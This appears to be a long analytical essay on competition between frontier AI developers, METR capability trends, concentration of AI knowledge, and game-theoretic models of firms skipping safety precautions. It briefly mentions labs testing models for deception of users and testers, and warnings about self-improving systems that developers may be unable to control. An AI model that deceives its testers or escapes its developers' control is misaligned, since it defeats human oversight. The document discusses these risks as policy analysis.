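# The race between large AI companies, the failures of regulation, and the case for slowing down

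## The companies, the pace of development, and the argument in four premises

A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, compete to build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Their leading products are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some critics argue that this competition damages both the rules meant to govern AI and the companies' own ethical work, and that slowing large-scale development must come before other fixes. Their opponents in government and industry reply that whoever slows down will lose the lead to someone else.

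### The companies

Five American developers matter most in this race. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and set off the present commercial contest when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is part of Google and uses its chips, data centres and income. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also builds its own models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes Grok, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead in late 2026, with their models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capability index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

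The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax compete with them. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model once copies are in circulation, which matters for how a slowdown could be maintained.

### How a frontier model is made

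The work falls into four stages, though in practice companies overlap and repeat them.

Pre-training comes first. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and run an enormous amount of text and other data through it. At each step the network predicts the next fragment of text, and a training program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. The computing power used to train and run models is called compute. Pre-training uses a great deal of it in one block with a definite start date, which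 makes it a natural point at which to slow development. In late November 2026, for example, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Later training, which developers usually call "post-training", turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. The model trains on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, it also attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review account that credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that the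 method is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. Companies also use post-training to teach models rules of conduct, such as refusing to help with weapons.

Staff then test the model. They measure what it can do, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and look for signs that it deceives its users or testers. Outside groups sometimes test it too, usually for a short time and through the same interface that customers use. Embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company, have more access, similar to an employee's. Time pressure is likely to be strong at this stage because the company has already paid to develop the model but is not yet earning revenue from it.

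When most American developers release a model, they keep its parameters on their own servers and sell access, while open-weight developers publish the parameters. A company can also use a model internally well before releasing it, including to build the next one, so the release date is a poor guide to when a model starts to have effects.

### How fast capability is growing

The most quoted measure of the pace of AI development is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

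Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March of that year. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, and then ran AI models on the same tasks. Models tend to do well on tasks that take a person minutes and badly on those that take days. For each model, METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs for the task, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. For frontier models at the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that length was around 50 minutes.

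The doubling time, d, is the number of months the horizon takes to double. If the trend continues, a horizon of H today will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. The March 2025 paper put d at about seven months for the period since 2019, or slightly more than a threefold increase each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report, puts it at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and finds that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, or about one every four months over the twenty months between the two reports. The tasks changed in between, so the two endpoints are not strictly comparable.

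The exact doubling time depends on which tasks and years are included. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Counting only models since 2024, it was 89 days, shorter than the November figure. Long tasks are also expensive to time, so METR had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 tasks in that set rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In an independent check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of the trend is therefore better established than any single model's horizon.

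The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A horizon also doesn't guarantee success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is based on the time needed by someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and a person who already knows the code would often be quicker.

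Analysts disagree about how far any of this carries over to ordinary work. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment and found models improving on those too, but from a lower level. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam accepts that the models' capabilities are impressive but objects to extrapolating from tidy tasks to messy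 ones.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could change the pace of development. METR looked for early signs of it at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. Competition between companies keeps outsiders from checking much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

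### The argument

The case for slowing down runs through four premises:

1. Large firms race for control of AI knowledge and the power it brings.
2. The race produces both over-regulation and under-regulation.
3. Ethical development needs time that the race removes, so slowing comes first.
4. A slowdown is feasible and worth its cost.

In the first premise, "AI knowledge" means the methods, trained models, data, skilled people and test results that a company needs to build and understand advanced AI. "Race" means something narrower than competition. A bakery that comes second still sells bread, but in a race, being first is worth so much more than being second that each rival gains by moving faster than it thinks wise. German Bender, an analyst at the Swedish think-tank Arena, wrote in Social Europe's *The global AI race* (2023) that in the contest that followed ChatGPT, the profit motive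 was driving companies to decisions "they probably should—and perhaps would prefer to—postpone." Some insiders now agree. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving systems that they may be unable to control.

Competition can make companies either less careful or more careful. In a race to the bottom, rivals cut safety or ethics work to keep up with one another, while in a race to the top they copy one another's better safety practices. Naam wants AI companies to race to the top on how much they publish. The formal theory of races can help explain which kind of race prevails. It treats the contest as a game between developers who can each take or skip precautions.

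The second premise claims that the race causes both under-regulation and over-regulation, which seem to conflict. Under-regulation means rules too weak, late or unenforced to prevent harms that outweigh the burden of preventing them. Over-regulation means rules whose burden outweighs the harm they prevent, or falls on the wrong activities or firms. On under-regulation, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and finds that companies and governments use it to dismantle rules. The clearest statement of the over-regulation claim comes from game theory. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that punishing every risky developer regardless of circumstances can leave society worse off when the race is short. This finding does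 not show that the race causes governments to write such rules, which the second premise also requires. One possible route is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, since an established company may welcome a rule that hurts smaller rivals more.

Premise three combines a claim about ethics with a claim about what should come first. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) argues that ethical review may lose authority inside companies as development cycles shorten. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related point about safety in an essay quoted by Axios, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. Someone could accept both statements and still think that the first step should be an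 enforceable law or more safety staff, with any loss of speed as a side effect.

The last premise needs three more terms. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. A pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops a defined activity, such as training larger models. Pacing lets development continue at a limited rate so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Even a slowdown that companies could easily carry out might not be worthwhile, because the harm from delaying medical and scientific benefits could outweigh the gain in safety.

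No writer cited here defends all four premises, and several would reject at least one. Bender saw a case for stopping or severely restricting some systems until people understand them better, but he mainly called for more and better regulation. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early paper on the game theory of AI races, finds conditions under which society does better if developers take more risks, which poses a problem for premise three. The first three premises diagnose a problem, and a reader could accept them all yet conclude that nothing useful can be done about the pace. The following sections discuss each premise in turn.

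### A race of firms and a race of states

The word "race" also covers contests between different kinds of players. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* counts hundreds of AI races, some between private companies and others between countries. Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, while states compete for economic and military advantage. A government can bind every company on its territory with one law, but no higher authority can bind states this way, so restraint between them depends on agreement and a way to verify compliance.

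In American politics, the race between states is a standard argument for leaving companies alone. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying that China would not join it and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters." *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on China's place in American AI policy, traces the argument through earlier debates over privacy rules and the break-up of large technology companies. The Stimson Center's *AI Unleashed* describes technology companies' lobbyists fending off oversight by warning that any delay would give China an advantage.

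Companies' advances also give governments a reason to fear falling behind, and the governments respond with money and encouragement. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes the resulting talk of a race as a further source of anxiety for everyone involved. Commercial disputes can also become national ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its models' abilities by training their own systems on Claude's answers. It also warned that foreign laboratories could remove the safeguards and pass the capabilities to their military and intelligence services.

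A slowdown has to address competition both among American companies and with China. If most of the pressure to move fast comes from rivalry between American companies, an American law could relieve much of it, but if it comes mainly from China, the same law might change little without an agreement between the two governments. Bender thought China's domestic market was large enough for AI to develop quickly there under entirely different rules, while *Regulate or Compete?* argues that people overestimate China's advantages, that Beijing does not put AI leadership above everything else, and that the American lead is big enough to allow for guardrails even if they slow innovation somewhat.

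## What it means to dominate AI knowledge, and what power follows

The premise that large firms race to dominate AI knowledge needs a definition of dominance, because a company can do well in AI without it. A company dominates AI knowledge for a given purpose if it holds knowledge that outsiders need and cannot reproduce or get elsewhere in time. Several companies can dominate jointly if outsiders have nowhere else to turn. How much a lead matters depends on the purpose and how much time it allows. A three-month lead matters little in translation software, where a customer can wait for a cheaper rival, but it could matter a great deal to anyone looking for flaws in other people's security.

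Dominating AI knowledge is different from having the largest market share, the most compute or the best product. A company can have the most customers because it started early or has a good sales force, while using methods that everybody knows. A company with a lot of compute can still trail in model performance. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 65% of the world's cloud computing business, according to a figure that the economist Cecilia Rikap gave some time after ChatGPT's release. Yet when Amazon published its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026, it only matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, as Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A product can be the best because of its design or price. A company can also hold decisive knowledge that it sells to nobody.

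### What the companies hold that others lack

No single figure measures how concentrated AI knowledge is, and the measures of its parts vary in age and quality. For skilled people, *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) cites a Tufts University study in which the top five AI employers had a median AI headcount of about 18,000, against 2,400 for those ranked sixth to twenty-fourth. These figures predate ChatGPT and the hiring that followed, so the ranking may have changed a good deal. Companies also get talent by buying start-ups, but this doesn't guarantee a lead. *Dismantling AI capitalism* (Verdegem, 2022) cites a count of 29 AI acquisitions by Apple since 2010, nearly twice Google's 15, yet Apple is not among the leading developers today.

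Compute is concentrated mainly because it is expensive. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes fixed costs that favour firms that can fund large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Research groups without that money can still study smaller models or more efficient methods, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its largest models. This also affects academic careers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that participation in elite AI conferences now correlates strongly with access to specialised hardware.

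Data is harder to measure, but even developers who publish their models' weights usually withhold it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a "data recipe", the account of what went into training that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes an exception, a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code for its national model. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* says large platforms have a competitive advantage because they can train on huge datasets of their own while newer firms face restrictions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on user feedback.

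Few companies make the leading finished models. Closed models hold the top four places in Mozilla's September ranking, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and open models hold the next four. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models. These figures cover models that companies have chosen to sell, so they leave out unreleased models, unpublished methods and most test results.

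Outsiders see these three only when a company lets them. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI started a pilot with embedded evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment and disclosure periods before publication among its protocols. The pilot gives outsiders some access, but OpenAI still sets the terms. The parts of AI knowledge with the worst statistics are probably also the most valuable, because a firm has little reason to hide what its rivals already have.

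### How public research becomes private advantage

Rikap explains this kind of concentration as "intellectual monopoly", a firm's lasting and exclusive control over knowledge, including knowledge that others helped to produce. A patent protects one invention for a fixed term and requires the inventor to publish how it works. An intellectual monopoly covers more and can last much longer, because the firm keeps drawing in new outside research and combining it with data, compute and internal know-how that nobody else has. In *Capitalism as Usual?*, Rikap (2023) considers the economist Cédric Durand's argument that digital firms of this kind have changed capitalism itself.

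An essay on antitrust policy from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) describes how a small, stable core of lead firms benefits from a shifting group of smaller ones. The smaller firms build specialised products on the lead firm's technology and compete with one another, which pushes them to specialise further instead of growing into rivals to the core. The lead firms capture much of the value of innovations they only partly developed, without needing to own the smaller firms. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* examines venture capital and cloud services as means of control without full ownership. Rikap adds that the cloud companies sell AI as a black box, so a customer can use the technology for years without learning how to build it.

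Verdegem reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of platforms. In his account of "AI capitalism", a company collects data from its users and trains better models on it, which bring in more users. Once the company is far enough ahead, it restricts access to its data and makes switching harder, a step he calls enclosure. The public has often paid for the start of this process. For example, Verdegem points out that the US National Science Foundation funded the research behind Google's search algorithm. His main example of enclosure is OpenAI, which set out to share its research with the public and came to depend on corporate investors, including Microsoft.

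The complaint is that companies give little back for the public research they use. Using it is not an abuse in itself, since governments fund it so that people will use it. Recent events are also hard for the theory to explain. Verdegem's 2022 table of the world's leading AI companies lists five American and three Chinese firms, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If the established giants had been able to absorb every important idea, these two newcomers would not have the best models now. Defenders of the theory can answer that the newcomers still need the giants' data centres. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that cloud owners are best placed to win whichever model succeeds, because every developer needs more and more compute. This evidence suggests that intellectual monopoly is better at explaining which companies profit from AI than which make discoveries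 first.

The solutions these writers propose don't require a slowdown either. Verdegem wants public computing power, data trusts (independent bodies that manage access to people's data) and more money to help universities keep their researchers. He doubts that breaking up the giant companies would help.

### The cryptography findings

In December 2026 the two leading companies had knowledge that others could use to do serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that each had discovered mathematical flaws in encryption methods the internet relies on. They made the discoveries independently while testing unreleased models, and the flaws are as old as the encryption methods. Both companies promptly told the US government, and officials had a say in the content and timing of the announcement. The companies have not named any affected algorithm, have restricted access to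 the findings, and are not publishing how or exactly when they found the flaws. They advise everyone else to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards built to resist quantum computers, which uses different mathematics and does not share the flaws.

This is close to a pure case of domination. Banks, hospitals and foreign governments would like to know which systems are weak and how badly, but they have to rely on what the two companies and American officials choose to tell them. The officials' statements are hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies announced on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting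 sensitive information." Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't check. The newsletter concludes that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private holding of two laboratories and the officials they consult.

Still, the case for secrecy is strong. Security researchers routinely hold back a flaw until users have had time to fix it, and publishing a method of attack before the world has changed its encryption would mostly help attackers. Anthropic has also published such work when the danger was low. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, neither of which affected any system in use. The secrecy in December therefore seems to reflect greater danger rather than a new preference for secrecy. This is better evidence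 that the companies behaved responsibly than that two firms should be making such decisions at all.

The finding is also evidence against a lasting monopoly. Two companies found weaknesses separately within the same few months, so a third with similarly strong models could presumably do so too. Anthropic and OpenAI make the same point when they say that American laboratories are not the only ones.

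### Who directs mathematics

The companies' mathematical results differ in that the answers are public. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems from an unreleased internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Ninety were on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost between $100 and $1,000.

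Anyone can read these proofs and build on them, so OpenAI does not dominate the theorems, but it controls the means of producing more. Nobody outside the company could run the model at the time, and OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

Mathematicians had already objected to the way companies were using their subject. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people had signed by the following week. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026), gives a full account of the argument. The signatories argued that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks for their models, while mathematicians value a problem for the ideas people develop in solving it. A quick true-or-false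 answer can use up the problem without supplying those ideas. The signatories also complained that hurried announcements left too little time to cite earlier work, and worried about what students would train on.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that these objections will not age well. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already work with proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that groups of them can interpret an AI system's work in the same way. He may well be right that mathematicians can understand such work, but he does less to address who chooses the problems.

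OpenAI has since given mathematicians more of a say. It approached several about an advisory board, and they instead set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members take no payment, publish their advice and will advise any company, but AGMAI says they have no decision-making power at any of them. For its next release, on 26 October, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the results. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* covers the Kakeya conjecture in geometry, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve, which the model disproved. OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and followed the experts' advice to use different release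 strategies for the three subjects.

So the company takes advice on how to publish but decides for itself what to attempt. It has also promised to fund workshops on major results produced by AI. These may be generous and useful, but they would give the company that has the model some influence over what mathematicians study next. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a summit of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, instead recommends partnerships with industry that the mathematics community guides. Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, fears that if the people running institutions merely believe AI can do all the mathematics, they may invite mathematicians only after making the important decisions.

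### From knowledge to money and influence

A company that leads in AI knowledge can earn more because some customers will pay extra for the best model. That revenue pays for the compute to train the next model, and investors add money because they expect further growth. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing share offerings that could break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A lead also lets a company choose its customers. Axios reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Such limits make sense for dangerous tools, but they put security firms without access at a disadvantage against competitors that have it.

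The income doesn't last unless the company keeps improving. Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. Once an open model can do a job well enough, customers have little reason to pay more for a closed one, and the closed developers must sell models that can do harder jobs. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason. Because each lead is short, the companies have a reason to race, which helps explain why they do. A firm with a secure monopoly could take its time.

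There is less evidence of social power, and much of it concerns power that companies could use rather than power they have demonstrably used. Companies could influence law through the information they hold. Officials need to know what the strongest models can do, but developers have most of the test results and may prefer rules that protect them from new rivals. The cryptography disclosure shows how close the relationship between officials and developers has become, though influence ran in both directions, since officials helped decide what the companies published.

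Influence over ideas is more diffuse. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, 68% used it to develop research ideas. The share among all scientists must be lower, since the study sampled only users. Still, a product that helps so many people decide what to investigate could shift a whole field without anyone intending it. OpenAI argued in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that a handful of companies and rich laboratories should not keep most of the gains from frontier AI, and it has offered free access to 200,000 researchers. Free access spreads the benefits, but it also makes more research depend on one supplier, and it does not include the methods behind the models.

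Verdegem argues that communities and workers should help decide which jobs to automate. Today, the companies that build AI systems and the employers who buy them make most of those decisions.

### Whether a lead of months is enough

The best evidence against the premise is how quickly others catch up. Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January on its own capability index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are secret. The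 gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen, so the smaller estimates may somewhat understate it.

The difference in ability between closed and open models can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If closed models' time horizon doubles every d months and open models are L months behind, the closed models' horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would give about 2.3. But Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizon doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both of Mozilla's trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months, though I don't expect fits to so few models to hold that well.

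All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it three months after release, anybody who depends on open weights is really six months behind. Rival companies may be less far behind, since Moonshot AI and others presumably have unreleased models too. Outsiders can't calculate the real lag for the cryptography findings, because Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the dates of discovery.

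People who download a model also don't get all the knowledge used to make it. They can run, study and adapt the model, which limits the leading companies' power over customers. But without the data recipe and training methods, they can't easily build its successor and have to wait for another company to publish one.

Whether a lead of a few months amounts to domination depends on what someone could do in that time. It is too short to hold a market for ordinary software, but probably long enough to settle a list of famous problems before anyone else can try. In cryptography, the lead may be long enough to exploit a flaw but too short for everyone to replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have sped up a plan that had years to run, and expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and expertise will probably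 take longer. If open-weight models match today's unreleased ones within six months or so, many of those organisations will still be using the weak encryption when anyone can use these models to find its flaws.

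## When competition makes firms careless: the race as a game

A company whose lead lasts only months has a reason to hurry, but it can hurry without cutting corners. Whether it cuts them depends on what it gains by skipping a precaution, what it risks, and what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can explain how these factors combine. Its models of AI races use invented numbers, so they can't measure how careless any real company is, but they show what would have to be true for competition to make sensible people careless.

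### The model

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts set out the basic model in *To regulate or not*. Two firms race to be first to dominate some field through AI, which takes W rounds of development at normal speed. In each round a firm either follows safety precautions, at a cost c, or skips them and develops s times as fast, where s is greater than 1. A firm that always skips them finishes in W/s rounds.

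In each round, firms share a small benefit b from product sales in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize B, and firms that finish together split it. A firm that skips safety precautions throughout has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and a firm that skips them half the time runs half that risk. The full model adds a chance in each round that someone detects a firm's unsafe work, in which case the firm loses that round's income.

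Leaving out detection, a firm's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm always safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Firm always unsafe | (1 − r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) |

These entries match the original when the detection terms are set to zero. They also match the simplified table in a follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. Most of the results depend on the bottom-left entry. An unsafe firm that meets a safe one wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, an average of sB/W per round, and keeps it with probability 1 − r. The safe firm gets only its share of the sales.

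The original paper also includes a conditionally safe firm, which starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. In the published payoff table, this firm runs no risk of disaster against an unsafe rival, although it skips precautions in every round after the first. Leaving out this risk is harmless when the prize is very large, because the firm has already lost the race by then, but it matters in long races.

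Firms in this model compare earnings, tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally try something at random, rather than calculating their best move. Most of the simulations use a population of 100 firms. When safe and unsafe firms are equally common, a firm is about as likely to meet one as the other, so the type with the larger row total in the table earns more. In a large population, that type takes over more readily than the other, and game theorists call it "risk dominant".

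### Two thresholds

Suppose the prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. The paper's own example has a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, with b = 4 and c = 1. Two safe firms then get B/(2W) each and two unsafe firms get (1 − r)sB/(2W) each, so safety is better for the pair when

r > 1 − 1/s.

Firms settle on safety only when the safe row has the larger total, which means B/(2W) > (1 − r)(sB/W + sB/(2W)), or

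r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a firm one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. With r = 60%, which lies between them, and a prize worth 100 per round, two safe firms get 50 each. If only one firm cuts corners, it gets 60 and its rival gets nothing. If both cut corners, they get 30 each. So each firm earns more by cutting corners whatever the other does, and both end up with 30 when they could have had 50. A rule that made both firms safe would benefit both, so having no rule is under-regulation.

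When r is above 78%, firms act safely without a rule because cutting corners is too dangerous. When r is below 33%, a ban on cutting corners lowers their joint payoff. At r = 10%, for example, two unsafe firms average 67.5 each, while two safe firms still get 50 each. Han and colleagues call a measure that suppresses risk-taking in this lower range "over-regulation".

The region between the thresholds contains two different problems. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives two conditions that together trap players in a bad outcome: each gains by defecting whatever the others do, and all would do better if nobody defected. With s = 1.5, both conditions hold from 33% up to 67%, which is 1 − 1/(2s). Above 67%, a firm with a safe rival does best to stay safe. At r = 70%, for example, it would get 50 by staying safe and 45 by cutting corners. If its rival cuts corners, though, it still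 does better to do the same, so two firms can remain stuck in an unsafe race that neither would have started. Convincing assurances could get them out. Below 67%, assurances aren't enough, because each firm would gain by breaking its word.

Adding firms raises the second threshold but does not change the first. For N firms, *To regulate or not* gives the second threshold as 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. With five firms and s = 1.5, it is 94%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one firm willing to cut corners, and one such firm can take the prize from all the others.

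### Whose welfare

Few developers would knowingly run a 33% chance of disaster. At a more ordinary 5%, a safety rule falls well inside the model's over-regulation region. This conclusion depends heavily on the model measuring welfare as the firms' own average earnings. The paper's supplement considers disasters that also hurt the rival firm and finds little change in short races, because a safe firm that has lost the prize has little left to lose. It does not consider harm to customers or the public.

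Adding such harm is simple. Let H now stand for the harm a disaster does to outsiders, in the same units as the prize. Two unsafe firms then produce s((1 − r)B − rH)/W per round for everyone together, against B/W from two safe ones. Safety is better when

r > (1 − 1/s) × B/(B + H).

If the harm to outsiders equals the prize, the first threshold falls from 33% to 17%. If it is nine times the prize, the threshold is 3.3%, and a rule that counted as over-regulation at a 5% risk now prevents a loss. The second threshold stays at 78% because firms don't bear the harm and so behave as before. Nearly all of the region of over-regulation becomes a region of under-regulation.

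A fair calculation also has to include what outsiders could gain from success, such as a new medicine. If success brings the public benefits worth nine times the prize and disaster does the same amount of harm, the threshold goes back up to about 18%. People who want strict rules and people who fear them disagree partly about the size of these public benefits and harms, and the original model includes neither.

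The model's payoffs are also averages per round, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast counts as 1.5 times as large. This makes sense for firms that can start a new race as soon as they finish one, but less sense for a prize that is won only once. Suppose the careful route to such a prize takes three years, the careless route takes two, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. The extra year reduces the prize's value to the careful pair by about 9%, so safety is better for them at any risk above 9%. If harm to outsiders of nine times the prize is also counted, the threshold is below 1%.

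### Long races

These results assume a race short enough for the prize to far outweigh everything else. In a long race, B/W is small compared with b, and firms care mainly about income along the way. Speed then no longer affects the pair's joint payoff, and detection matters instead. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, two safe firms earn 1 per round each and two unsafe firms earn 2(1 − r), so the pair does better by being safe when the risk r is above 50%.

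*To regulate or not* finds that firms in long races can be too careful. Part of this finding comes from the omission in the payoff table. With no detection, conditionally safe firms take over in the published formula once the risk reaches 25%, which leaves a wide range of risks where firms are careful but would earn more by taking chances. If the payoffs include the risk that these firms' conduct implies, they take over only once the risk reaches 50%, and that range disappears. The rest of the finding holds up. If each unsafe firm is detected half the time, always-safe firms prevail at every level of risk, though below 33% the pair would earn more by taking chances. The paper recommends less monitoring in such cases, based on the same limited notion of welfare.

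It is hard to say which kind of race AI companies are in. They have large incomes now and hope for much larger ones, so the answer depends on how close they think the prize is.

### Sanctions, rewards and promises

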